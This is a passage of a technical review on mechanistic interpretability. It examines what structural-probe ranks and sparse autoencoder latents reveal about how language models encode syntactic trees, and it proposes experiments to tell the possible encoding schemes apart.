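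Hewitt and Manning's main scores came from square matrices, which have about a million entries for a layer of 1,024 dimensions. A matrix with 64 rows has a sixteenth as many and does about as well. They interpret a larger $k$, the number of rows, as meaning that the network devotes more of its capacity to syntax. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) summarizes their result as showing that syntax lies in a "fairly low-rank subspace" of BERT's vectors.

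The probe's low rank doesn't imply that a network has only a few syntactic features, roughly one per dimension, that it reuses in every sentence. Such a small set would fit well with the reduction to single-token features, because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could easily hold a few dozen entries for syntax.

### Ranks for current models

Most recent work reuses the 2019 rank without measuring it again. Vigneaux and colleagues fix the rank $k$ at 64 for all five of their networks and cite Hewitt and Manning for the choice, and Chen and Chin use 64 for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

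The polar probe is an exception. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested it with different numbers of dimensions on Llama 2 7B, whose layers have 4,096, and 128 was best for undirected edges, for relation types and for the two combined. They concluded that the space for a complete syntactic tree need not be unreasonably large, contrary to a theoretical prediction from 1987. But there are only about 40 relation types, so about 40 dimensions should have been enough if each type had one direction and nothing else mattered. The extra dimensions may be needed because edges of one type differ in some further way, or they may only help a linear map handle noisy vectors.

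In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of probe dimensions, from 2 to 1,024, on Llama 3.1 8B. They probed small networks of facts instead of parse trees: which variable is greater than which, how objects lie on a grid, who helps or follows whom, family trees and metro maps. Each text stated the relations in random order and then listed the entities, and the probe read the vectors at that final list. About 32 dimensions gave most of the achievable performance, measured by Spearman correlation over distances.

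This is the only one of the three sweeps to use a score based on distances, but it is weak evidence about sentences. An ordering of variables is a chain of one repeated relation, and reusing a single direction puts all distances along the chain in the right order. For this domain, the score for relation types peaked at 2 dimensions, so low rank probably does go with a reusable feature here. The entities also came from a pool of only 13 names, so a code with one direction per name would easily fit into 32 dimensions. New names lowered the scores much more than new wordings of the relations did, though the scores stayed far above chance. This suggests that the probes relied partly on the particular names.

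### Sixty-four dimensions and one sentence

The rank of 64 that Hewitt and Manning found is small compared with the representation's 1,024 dimensions, but it is large enough to fit the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words, since an exact embedding of a tree with $n$ words takes $n-1$ dimensions. Their distance score covers sentences of 5 to 50 words, so 64 dimensions are more than enough for any one of their trees, whatever the features are.

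The experiment also shows that a single 64-dimensional projection works for all sentences. The sentences therefore share a space, but they may not share directions within it, since a random branch embedding can use new directions in each sentence.

The network's own code for trees may occupy more than the probe's 64 dimensions. Suppose the code were spread over 500 dimensions, with an independent random direction for every edge. A probe with 64 rows could project those 500 dimensions onto 64 at random and stretch the result to restore the lengths. Each edge would then have a nearly random direction in the 64-dimensional space, and the distances would be right on average, with the same errors as in a random branch embedding. The probe's rank $k$ is the number of dimensions that are enough to read the tree to a given accuracy. The network may use more dimensions to encode the tree, and it may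 also use those 64 for other things, so $k$ is a poor measure of the capacity devoted to syntax.

### What each naming scheme predicts

If the names are positions, a probe needs about as many dimensions as the longest sentence has words, which is about 50 for the sentences in Hewitt and Manning's distance score. If they are grammatical roles, it needs 42 dimensions, one for each relation in the Penn Treebank. Both numbers are a little under 64, so in either case, given some noise, one would expect accuracy to level off somewhere between 64 and 128 dimensions.

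Tags made for each sentence have no fixed number that would set the probe's rank. Each extra dimension makes the tags closer to perpendicular, so the rank a probe needs depends on how much error is tolerable. In 64 dimensions, the standard deviation of a squared distance is about 0.18 for words one edge apart and 1.06 for words six edges apart. These errors are also consistent with a probe that has a high UUAS but an imperfect distance correlation.

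The probe's low rank doesn't rule out even naming by word. Tens of thousands of names can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions, but they don't have to be.

### More directions than dimensions

A space of $k$ dimensions has room for at most $k$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more if small overlaps are allowed. For example, 1,000 random directions in 64 dimensions form about 500,000 pairs. A typical pair has a cosine of about 0.125, positive or negative, and only about 11 pairs have a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value.

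Overlaps between features cause errors only when the features are active together. A 25-word sentence uses at most 25 of the 50,000 word names a vocabulary might have, and if the names point in random directions, those 25 are usually nearly perpendicular to one another. The errors are then those of the random tags, plus those from repeated words such as the two instances of "the". So a probe of rank 64 is compatible with a dictionary of 50,000 names. This is the superposition hypothesis applied to the probe's own space, and it means that rank limits how many features can be exactly perpendicular, not how many there are.

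Classifying relation types can take fewer dimensions than encoding tree distances. Diego-Simón and colleagues remark that a circle, which lies in two dimensions, could separate many relation types if the readout were slightly nonlinear. For tree distances, the names in one sentence must be nearly perpendicular, not merely distinct.

### Low-dimensional subspaces for other properties

The low rank might still be remarkable if few other linguistic properties had it. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace that holds each of several linguistic properties in ELMo and BERT-base. For each $d$, they jointly trained a linear projection to $d$ dimensions and a small neural network that predicts the property from the projected vectors. They took the smallest $d$ whose accuracy was within 5 percentage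 points of the best.

The properties were a word's part of speech (45 tags), the type of relation between two linked words (45 labels), and the identity of a word's head. For comparison they built control tasks, with labels assigned arbitrarily, which test whether any labelling at all would fit into a few dimensions. The smallest dimensions, with those for the control task in brackets, were:

| Layer | Part of speech | Relation type | Head |
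|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 5 (256) | 3 (512) | 13 (17) |
| BERT, layer 4 | 6 (128) | 5 (256) | 13 (10) |
| BERT, layer 8 | 7 (256) | 5 (64) | 13 (12) |
| BERT, layer 12 | 10 (256) | 6 (24) | 20 (11) |

Linguistic properties normally take up few dimensions. Even the context-free input layers encode part of speech in 4 to 6 dimensions. The control tasks for parts of speech and relation types mostly needed far more, so the small numbers reflect something about how these networks organise grammar.

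Finding the head, in the last column, is the property closest to tree distance. It took more dimensions than the other two properties, and its arbitrary control took about as many, or fewer. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control was too easy, because it has only three distinct labels and their network could memorise which label each word gets. If so, the column has no useful control and can't show whether 13 dimensions is compact for a relation between words.

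The results on relation types also confirm that the number of dimensions isn't the number of features. In ELMo's first layer, three dimensions were enough to tell 45 relation labels apart with about 93% accuracy. These numbers aren't directly comparable to the structural probe's 64 dimensions, however. Hernandez and Andreas accepted a 5-point loss in accuracy, while Hewitt and Manning reported the rank at which accuracy stopped rising. Hernandez and Andreas also used a nonlinear network to read the labels, while the structural probe uses only a squared distance. Linear classifiers did somewhat worse than the network on the same subspaces, so part of the information there is nonlinear.

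A small subspace can also be spread across many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas needed more than half of BERT's 768 individual coordinates to match the accuracy they got from ten or fewer directions that could each combine coordinates.

### Edges need fewer dimensions than distances

Hewitt and Manning's figure plots tree reconstruction accuracy against rank, but not distance correlation. The polar probe's sweep likewise scored edges and their labels. This matters because reconstruction accuracy and distance correlation should need very different ranks.

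The random branch embedding shows why. It gives every edge a random direction of length 1 in $k$ dimensions. If two edges meet at a word, the squared distance between their outer ends is 2 plus or minus twice the cosine between the edges. The spanning tree goes wrong when this squared distance is less than 1, the squared length of an edge. That requires a cosine larger than 0.5 in absolute value, with the sign that brings the ends closer. Cosines this large become very rare as $k$ grows.

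For distant words, the error in a squared distance over $m$ edges has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m(m-1)/k}$, which shrinks only with the square root of $k$. Take one pair of words six edges apart and another pair seven edges apart, on paths with no edge in common. The difference between their two squared distances is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60/k+84/k}=12/\sqrt{k}$. Treating it as Gaussian gives the last column:

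| Dimensions | Chance that two edges meeting at a word produce a false edge | Chance that distances 6 and 7 come out in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 37% |
| 32 | 0.15% | 32% |
| 64 | below 0.01% | 25% |
| 128 | below 0.01% | 17% |
| 256 | below 0.01% | 9% |
| 1,024 | below 0.01% | 0.4% |

A 25-word sentence has perhaps 40 pairs of edges that share a word. A spanning tree built on random tags would therefore contain roughly one wrong edge in 16 dimensions and would be nearly perfect in 32. Beyond that, the UUAS can hardly improve, while the order of long distances keeps improving up to the full width of the layer.

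Real vectors are noisier than this, so a plateau at 64 or 128 instead of 32 is not surprising. The calculation could also explain the agreement that Hewitt and Manning found curious. The rank at which random directions stop colliding depends on the geometry of the space and hardly at all on the network, so ELMo and both sizes of BERT would need about the same rank. But roles and positions explain the agreement equally well, because all three networks were given the same sentences with the same 42 relations.

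A plateau in the UUAS is thus weak evidence about the code, and the distance correlation would be more informative. If positions or roles serve as perpendicular names, the correlation should stop rising once the probe has a dimension for each name. If the names are random tags that the network spreads over hundreds of dimensions, the correlation should keep rising well past 64 dimensions. No published curve seems to show such a continued rise for parse trees.

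### Measurements that would separate the schemes

The required rank should grow differently with sentence length under each scheme. Under naming by position, it should grow in proportion to length, so a probe trained and tested on 10-word sentences should need about 10 dimensions and one for 50-word sentences about 50. Under naming by role, length shouldn't matter once all the relations occur. With random tags, reaching a given UUAS should take only slightly more dimensions in longer sentences, because the chance of a false edge falls so fast with $k$.

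Any such test has to account for long sentences being harder at every rank. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that accuracy falls with the distance between two linked words and with the depth of the head, and long sentences have more distant links and deep heads. The test should therefore compare the rank at which each group of sentences reaches, say, 95% of its own best score, rather than the scores themselves. The 2024 study of the polar probe plots performance against sentence length and depth for different models, but not for different ranks. The 2026 study of semantic structures found that scores drop as entities are added, but it also reports the effects of size and rank separately.

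Sentences of the same length can have different numbers of relation types. "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" has 11 words and 10 edges but only four relations: determiner, subject, complement clause, and the marker "that". If the names are roles, the probe's 11 points lie in a four-dimensional space. If they are positions or tags, the points span 10 dimensions. One could check this without new training by subtracting the average of the 11 points and computing the singular values, which measure how far the points spread along each successive perpendicular direction. The values should fall sharply after the fourth if the names are roles, but not until after the tenth if they are positions or tags.

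One could also test how widely the code is spread by randomly projecting the points of a full-sized probe into 64 dimensions. If the projected points recover edges as well as a trained 64-dimensional probe does, the 2019 plateau is no evidence of the size of the network's own code. If they do much worse, the trained probe must have found directions that matter more than the rest, and those would be the natural place to look for a small set of names.

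## Whether sparse autoencoder latents recover syntactic structure

We can learn little from a probe's rank about how a network encodes the identities of heads and ancestors, because 64 dimensions have room for tens of thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder allows a more direct search because it yields a list of candidate features. If ancestor features keep the same meaning across sentences, some of the autoencoder's latents should correspond to them.

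### What each naming scheme predicts

An ancestor latent would be active on a word and every word below it in the tree, which in English usually form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. The naming scheme determines which stretches share a latent. The last three columns list the words on which each latent would be active.

| Naming scheme | A latent it predicts | "The dog chased the cat" | "Yesterday the dog chased the cat" | "The cat chased the dog" |
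|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | inside the subject phrase | the dog | the dog | the cat |
| Position | at or below the word in slot 2 | the dog | the | the cat |
| Word | at or below "dog" | the dog | the dog | the dog |
| Tag made for the sentence | none | none | none | none |

If the tags are made for each sentence, the SAE would rebuild the rest of each activation and leave the tags out. Information about the tree would then be in the reconstruction error, the difference between an activation and the SAE's copy of it.

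Ancestor latents differ from simple role labels, which are active only on the word that has the role. A subject label, for example, is active on "dog" but not on its "the". Suppose each word had only one latent, for its own role, and all latents were perpendicular and had strength 1. Any two words with different roles would differ in exactly two latents, so their squared distance would be 2 wherever they were in the tree, and two determiners would be at distance 0. To produce tree distances, the subject's latent must also be active on the words below the subject.

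In left-to-right models, which most SAE studies use, some of these latents can't be active everywhere they should be, because the model hasn't yet processed the later words. The vector of an opening "the" can encode at most a prediction that a subject phrase has begun. The clearest place to look for these latents is on words after a phrase's head, such as "about birds" in "She read a book about birds".

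### The probe distance in terms of latents

An SAE splits the activation of word $i$ into a constant, a sum over latents and an error:

$$h_i=b+\sum_f a_{if}\,d_f+\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $a_{if}$ is the strength of latent $f$ on word $i$, $d_f$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. The constant cancels when the probe subtracts one word from another. Writing $\hat h_i$ for the SAE's copy of $h_i$, the predicted distance is

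$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=\sum_{f,g}(a_{if}-a_{jf})(a_{ig}-a_{jg})\,G_{fg}+2\,B(\hat h_i-\hat h_j)\cdot B(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)+\lVert B(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)\rVert^2,$$

$$G_{fg}=(Bd_f)\cdot(Bd_g).$$

The first term is the part that latents explain. It is computed from the two words' lists and the table $G$, which holds the inner products of the latents' directions. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, $G$ has about 128 million distinct entries, all of which can be computed from 64 numbers per latent if the probe has 64 dimensions. With 80 latents active on each word, two words differ in at most 160 latents, so the term uses at most 12,880 entries.

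Perpendicular ancestor latents would need only the table's diagonal, but SAE training favours a different dictionary. In the running example, the ancestor code gives the first "the" two features, "below the subject" and its own, and gives "dog" only the one for the subject. The code uses six active features over the whole sentence, but an SAE can rebuild the same five points with four active latents, one each for "determiner of the subject", "subject", "determiner of the object" and "object". The sparsity penalty is lower for these four latents, whether it counts the active latents or adds up their strengths.

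The lists of "the" and "dog" then have no latent in common. The distance is still correct because the direction for "determiner of the subject" contains the direction for "subject". The squared lengths of the two directions are 2 and 1 and their inner product is 1, so the distance is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Without the inner product it would be 3, the same as the distance from that "the" to "cat", so all the evidence that this "the" belongs to "dog" is in the table.

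The table is the same for every sentence, so the reduction to single-token features still holds, but carrying it out takes more than a list of labeled latents. Therefore, if no latent were found for "inside the subject phrase", that would not show that the network lacks the feature.

### What the training loss leaves out

The loss of an SAE rewards it for rebuilding variance, and the tree may account for very little of that. Take a latent whose direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and let $s$ be its true strength on some word. Under the loss with a penalty $\lambda$ on total activation, the best value for the latent is the $a$ that minimises $(s-a)^2+\lambda a$:

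$$a=s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ \text{ if } s>\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\qquad a=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 0.4 disappears, and one of strength 0.8 shrinks to 0.3, which cuts its contribution to a squared distance from 0.64 to 0.09. The structural probe has no such threshold, so it can multiply a step of 0.4 by 2.5 to get an edge of length 1.

Top-k SAEs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ most active latents on each token. But a word six edges below the root needs up to six latents for its ancestors, and these compete for the $k$ places with latents for the word's spelling, its meaning and the topic of the text.

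Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trained several kinds of SAE on a billion activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs explained between 60% and 79% of the variance, depending on the type of SAE and text. Even the best of them could therefore miss a syntactic tree entirely if it made up 5% of the variance.

Because the loss never compares tokens, using it also amounts to assuming that the latents on one token are independent of those on every other, as Lubana and colleagues prove. Ancestor latents would violate this assumption, because all the words of a phrase share them. Real activations violate it too, since a window of 500 earlier tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of a token's vector.

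Lubana and colleagues tested which part of the activations SAEs capture by splitting each sequence of vectors into two parts with equal energy, one that changes slowly along the text and one that changes quickly. They then measured how similarly the latents and each part arrange the tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The latents scored 0.54 against the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part. A feature that stays constant over a long phrase belongs mostly to the slow part, so SAEs might represent it poorly, though this matters little for a two-word phrase such as "the dog".

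### Limits set by the architecture

The type of SAE also restricts what it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the region of activation space in which each latent can be active. In basic SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which add a threshold, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a concept can have its own latent only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. In a top-k SAE the regions are pyramids, so concepts have to differ in direction. A top-k SAE also activates the same number of latents on every token, which is appropriate only if all concepts take up the same number of dimensions.

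Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on data ranging from synthetic points to real model activations. SAEs missed the concepts that broke their assumptions. SpaDE, a new type of SAE that drops both assumptions, recovered concepts that the others missed. They conclude that no single type of SAE is best for all concepts, and that switching types can reveal new concepts or hide old ones.

Ancestor features fit the flat-boundary condition fairly well. If being inside the subject phrase adds the same step to every vector, a flat boundary can separate words inside the phrase from words outside it, as long as other features don't vary too much in the same direction. Ancestor features fit top-k SAEs less well, because a word at depth 1 needs one ancestor latent and a word at depth 10 may need ten.

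An SAE could miss the higher ancestors in a fading list, in which each word's vector contains a fraction of its head's vector. If the fraction is one half, a word's own name has strength 1 in its vector, its head's name 0.5 and the next ancestor's 0.25. An SAE that drops everything below 0.3 would keep the word and its head but lose all the higher ancestors. Someone reading its latents could then wrongly conclude that the network stores only heads.

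Syntax might also lie along a curved surface, as Diego-Simón and colleagues suggested when probes failed on long and deep edges. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE breaks such a surface into pieces if the number of active latents is no larger than the surface's dimension, so that neighbouring points activate different latents. A researcher would see many narrow latents and no sign that they cover the same surface.

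### Transformers trained on formal grammars

For natural text, nobody knows for certain which features a network should have. Artificial grammars remove part of this uncertainty, because the researcher has written the rules that generate the text. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers, with two layers and 128 dimensions, on three such languages. These were matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, and a fragment of English with only subject-verb-object sentences. More than 99% of the strings the transformers generated followed the rules. Menon and colleagues then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer.

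Some latents found in the bracket language were active only above a certain nesting depth, such as 11 when the average was 8.3. Each describes a single token at a time. With one such latent for each depth, the squared distance between two words would equal the difference between their depths, so "dog" and "cat", which are at the same depth, would be at distance 0.

Other latents in the same language linked brackets to their partners. Each latent's values fell in a few narrow ranges, and its value on an opening bracket determined its value on the matching closing bracket, usually at shallow depths. These values resemble tags from a small pool, except that the tag is encoded in how strongly one latent is active instead of in which latent is active. Recording only whether latents are on or off would therefore miss it.

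In the arithmetic language, one latent was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. In the English fragment, Menon and colleagues found latents for every part of speech but did not report any for phrases.

These results depended heavily on how Menon and colleagues trained the SAEs. They put each SAE's reconstructions back into the transformer and counted how often the output still followed the grammar. For English, the top-k SAEs averaged 92% without normalisation and 0.4% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. SAEs with a penalty on total activation never averaged above 1.2% on English, and they consistently failed to produce interpretable latents in any of the languages. Even the interpretable latents seemed to have no causal role, since changing the values of the latents for adjectives or for the missing expression did not change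 what the transformer generated.

A latent that correlates with depth or part of speech may therefore be a by-product of the SAE's training. However, these transformers are tiny, and a two-layer network may not use the same representations as a large model.

### Grammatical latents in language models

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found latents they could label by grammatical role in a real language model, the small Pythia-70m. They used garden path sentences, which at first suggest one parse and turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if he signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts the main clause. Using SAEs with 32,768 latents each, they identified the latents that most affected the model's choice between the two continuations. They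 labelled all 65 for this type of sentence and all 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song".

Most of the latents were active on one particular word, such as "the", and came from the lowest layers. But in the upper layers, Hanna and Mueller found latents for the subjects of embedded clauses, for object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases, and for places where a subordinate clause could end. Changing the activity of the latents for subjects, objects and clause boundaries reversed the model's preferred reading, so these latents help determine which reading this model prefers.

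These latents only partly fit role naming. Hanna and Mueller describe them as active on the subject or object itself, and nothing indicates that they are also active on the words below it in the parse tree. But their labels come from the texts on which each latent was most strongly active, so weak activity across the rest of a phrase would be easy to miss. One could check this with a parsed corpus by comparing a latent's average activity on subjects, on words inside subject phrases, and on words elsewhere.

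Hanna and Mueller came closest to connecting latents with a syntactic probe. They trained small neural networks on the Penn Treebank to predict from two words' vectors whether one word depends on the other, and in which direction. On the ambiguous sentences, these probes gave some probability to both parses. When Hanna and Mueller traced the probes' output back through the language model, they found the same latents. This connects the latents with single edges, but doesn't show whether they also account for the distances between words that are far apart.

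In a much larger study, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (September 2026) searched for parts of speech in a public SAE with 131,072 latents for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the model's output. They used a treebank of about 252,000 English words with 17 part-of-speech tags. For each tag, they trained a classifier on the latents, ranked the latents by their weight, and kept just enough of the top ones that 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one. This gave 498 latents across all tags, and a classifier that used only those did nearly as well as one that used all the latents.

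| Input to the part-of-speech classifier | Accuracy | Average F1 over tags |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 498 selected latents, cross-validated | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings, no context | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Control with random tags for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Bondielli and colleagues found no latent that was exclusive to one tag. They scored how exclusively each group of latents belonged to its tag, where 1 would mean that no other group was active on the tag's words and 0.06 is chance. The average was 0.27. Adjective latents were often active on nouns, even in sentences without adjectives, so they can't represent which adjective depends on which noun. Another group of latents was active on the first word of a sentence, and when the researchers added text in front, it was active on the new first word instead.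 These latents represent a word's own position in the sentence. A latent that identified an ancestor in the syntax tree by its position would also have to be active on the words below that ancestor.

The SAE latents may mostly reflect which word is present, because the embeddings, which contain no context, predicted the tags exactly as well. This makes it doubtful that word identity plays only a minor role, as Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the random-tag control. They themselves suggest that latents for individual word forms would be enough for closed classes such as determiners.

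If latents barely improve on word identity for parts of speech, which are usually clear from a word's immediate context, they would probably do worse on ancestors. But layer 30 is a poor place to look for syntax. Structural probes for BERT-large work best on the middle layers, and layers near the output may be more specialized for predicting the next word. Bondielli and colleagues leave dependency relations to future work.

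The garden path experiments in *Priors in Time* come closer to whole parses. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, but readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. Lubana and colleagues grouped the words of such sentences by the similarity of their latents, and the groups followed the misleading parse. They then used a modified SAE that first predicts as much of each vector as it can from earlier tokens and applies sparse latents only to the remainder. Groups based on the predictable part followed the correct parse. Across 50 generated garden path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat", only the predictable part gave similar results for both.

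These results have two weaknesses as evidence that SAEs lose the tree. First, grouping words by the similarity of their latents uses no table of weights, so two latents count as unrelated even if their directions largely overlap. An efficient dictionary might use such overlap to store the link between a determiner and its noun. Second, the ordinary SAEs explained about as much variance as the modified one, so the parse could still be in their latents in a form that simple similarity doesn't show.

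The other weakness is that Gemma-2-2B processes text left to right. It computes the vector for "man" before it has read "the boat", so that vector can't encode which parse is correct. It could encode both parses, and Hanna and Mueller did find latents for both readings active on the same ambiguous words in Pythia-70m. The similarities that Lubana and colleagues measured may then depend on which parse each method weights more heavily.

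### Latents built from roles and fillers

An SAE dictionary could also have an internal structure of its own. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy start from tensor product representations, an older proposal for storing structure in vectors. In such a representation, a vector $r$ stands for a role, such as subject, and a vector $f$ stands for its filler, such as "actor". Their outer product $f\otimes r$, a table of all products of one number from each, stands for "actor as subject". The representation of a sentence is the sum of these tables. For "the actor will see the chef", it is

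$$f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}}+f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}}+f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{object}} .$$

Zhang and McCoy fitted such sums, followed by a linear map, to the vectors of three language models and three sentence-embedding models. They derived the weights of an SAE from the fit, with one latent for each pair of role and filler, and compared it with SAEs trained in the usual way. They scored each latent by the probability that it is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't. Trained top-k SAEs scored between 72.5% and 97.9%, depending on the model, and the derived SAEs between 94.9% and 99.98%. The derived SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than the trained ones.

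The construction explains part of the table $G$. Before the linear map, the inner product of two latents is the product of the inner products of their parts:

$$(f\otimes r)\cdot(f'\otimes r')=(f\cdot f')\,(r\cdot r').$$

Zhang and McCoy used 77 occupations as both subjects and objects, along with 5 verbs, which gives 159 latents and a table with 12,720 distinct entries. All of these entries follow from two smaller tables, one for the 82 words and one for the 3 roles. A table with this structure would partly provide the explanation of feature directions that Apollo Research found missing.

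The evidence on parse trees is indirect. Every sentence followed the template "the … will … the …", so the subject was always the second word and the object always the sixth. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a latent for "actor as subject" from a latent for "actor as second word". The SAEs also read one vector per sentence instead of one per word. For the language models, this was the vector at the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to later work.

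The idea could be extended by having each word's vector bind its ancestors to roles such as "this word", "its head" and "its head's head". In "the dog chased the cat", the vector for "dog" would contain "dog" as the word itself, and the vector for the first "the" would contain "dog" as the head. If the roles are perpendicular, these two bindings of "dog" are too, so they don't cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. With all fillers perpendicular, "dog" and its "the" would be at squared distance 5, while "dog" and "cat", which share "chased" as their head, would be at 2. A structural probe can correct these distances, because a linear map can send every binding of "dog" to the same direction, which restores the ancestor code. An SAE would still have separate latents for "dog as the word itself" and "dog as head", and their connection to the same dog would again appear only in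 the table $G$. Because this version identifies ancestors by word, it would also confuse two dogs in one sentence.

### Trees of features and trees of words

Several recent SAEs have trees built into them, but these are trees of concepts. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), a latent can have a parent, in which case it can be active only on tokens where the parent is also active. One parent latent is active on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", and its children are active on more specific cases. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also arranges latents from general to specific, and reports that this improved reconstruction for layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. After training, such a tree is the same for every text, whereas each sentence has its own parse tree, with words as its nodes.

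Tree SAE's hierarchy of latents could still match a sentence's syntactic tree if the latents stood for syntactic roles. For example, a latent for "inside the determiner of the subject" could be active only where the latent for "inside the subject phrase" is active, as Tree SAE requires of a child and its parent.

Cao and colleagues show that this condition alone isn't enough. Their latent for expressions of time also had an apparent child that was active on "Republican" and "Democrat", tokens where the parent was only weakly active. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. Ancestor features would pass this test too, because a determiner's vector contains both its own step and the step for the subject phrase. If the two steps are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with their sum.

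A Tree SAE's loss requires the parent latents to reconstruct as much as they can by themselves, which would favor keeping the two steps as separate latents where an ordinary SAE merges them. It might therefore be better at finding ancestor features than the SAEs researchers have used so far. Cao and colleagues evaluated it on semantic hierarchies, and nobody seems to have looked for phrases among its latents.

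### What a failed search would mean

In October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and considered what follows when a search for a grammatical feature fails. They list the chosen representation, the constraints of the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure as possible causes. For a missing "inside the subject phrase" latent, each has its own check:

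- the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, which one can test by fitting a structural probe to the same layer first;
- the dictionary may merge ancestor steps or split them by word, which should show up in the table $G$;
- the SAE's training text may contain too few of the relevant constructions;
- the encoder, a single pass through one layer, may pick worse latents than a slower search for the best few latents on each token would.

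Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an inactive latent does not necessarily mean the information is missing. In absorption, a specialised latent activates in place of a broader one on certain tokens. For example, a latent for "the" in subject position could activate on those tokens in place of a latent for "inside the subject phrase".

The sparsity setting alone can determine whether an SAE recovers most features or few. The survey cites an experiment on synthetic data in which top-k SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with 20 active latents per input and 23.4% with 50. For parse trees, by contrast, the number of ancestors varies from word to word and nobody knows what else the vector holds, so there is no obvious way to choose the setting in advance.

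No published study seems to have trained a structural probe on SAE latents, on an SAE's reconstructions of the activations or on its reconstruction errors. Structural-probe studies, including the recent one by Vigneaux and colleagues, use raw activations. Hanna and Mueller identified latents for a few roles, but nobody seems to have searched systematically for latents that correspond to dependency relations.

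The experiment could use existing language models. One would fit the same kind of probe to the SAE's reconstructions, its reconstruction errors and the original activations, then compare the distance correlations. If names are roles or positions, the probe should do almost as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations. If names are tags made for each sentence, it should do badly on the reconstructions and well on the errors. But it would also do well on the errors if the tree were encoded with reusable names too weak for the SAE to reconstruct, so comparing the three correlations would not distinguish these two cases.

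Training an SAE on the probe's output $Bh_i$, which has 64 numbers per word, would help with this. The probe discards most information unrelated to distances, so the tree should account for a large share of the remaining variance, and representing it would reduce the SAE's reconstruction error. If names are reused across sentences, a small dictionary with a few active latents per word should then reconstruct the points of new sentences, but no small dictionary could do this if tags are made for each sentence. Latents for plain word order would probably appear in either case, since a probe can lower its loss by using word order. To separate them from latents for ancestors named by position, one would have to check whether their activity follows the tree or just the order of the words.

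## Which description the model itself uses

A structural probe and a sparse autoencoder both describe what a researcher can compute from a network's activations, which may differ from what the network's later layers compute from them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) contrasts probing, which measures how much syntactic knowledge a model encodes, with causal analysis, which looks for the mechanisms that influence its behaviour. In a causal analysis, researchers typically change an activation partway through the network, let the remaining layers run, and compare the predictions. According to *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), the feature under study must be the only thing that changes.

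### What an intervention would have to show

In the unfinished sentence "The nurse saw the sons of the teacher who", the clause starting with "who" can describe either noun. The next word can show which, since "were" fits the sons and "was" fits the teacher. In Universal Dependencies, "who" depends on the verb of its clause, and that verb depends on the noun the clause describes. If the clause describes the teacher, "who" is 2 edges from "teacher" and 3 from "sons". If it describes the sons, the distances are reversed. So if the model uses the probe's distances, moving "who" from the first arrangement to the second within the probe's subspace should make "were" more likely.

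The smallest change to an activation $h$ that moves its point from $Bh$ to a chosen point $x'$ is

$$\Delta = B^{T}(BB^{T})^{-1}(x'-Bh).$$

The edit changes only the directions that the probe uses. If it had no effect on the predicted next word, later layers would have to get the attachment from somewhere else.

To test a latent, one changes its strength from $a$ to $a'$ by adding $(a'-a)\,d$ to the activation, where $d$ is the latent's direction. Strengthening a latent for "plural subject" should make "were" more likely than "was" without changing the tense or the choice of verb.

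Editing distances and editing ancestor features can be the same experiment. In the ancestor code, the two points for "who" differ only in the feature "teacher lies at or above this word". Switching it off raises the distance between "who" and "teacher" from 2 to 3 and lowers the distance between "who" and "sons" from 3 to 2. A successful edit would therefore not show whether the model uses distances or ancestor features.

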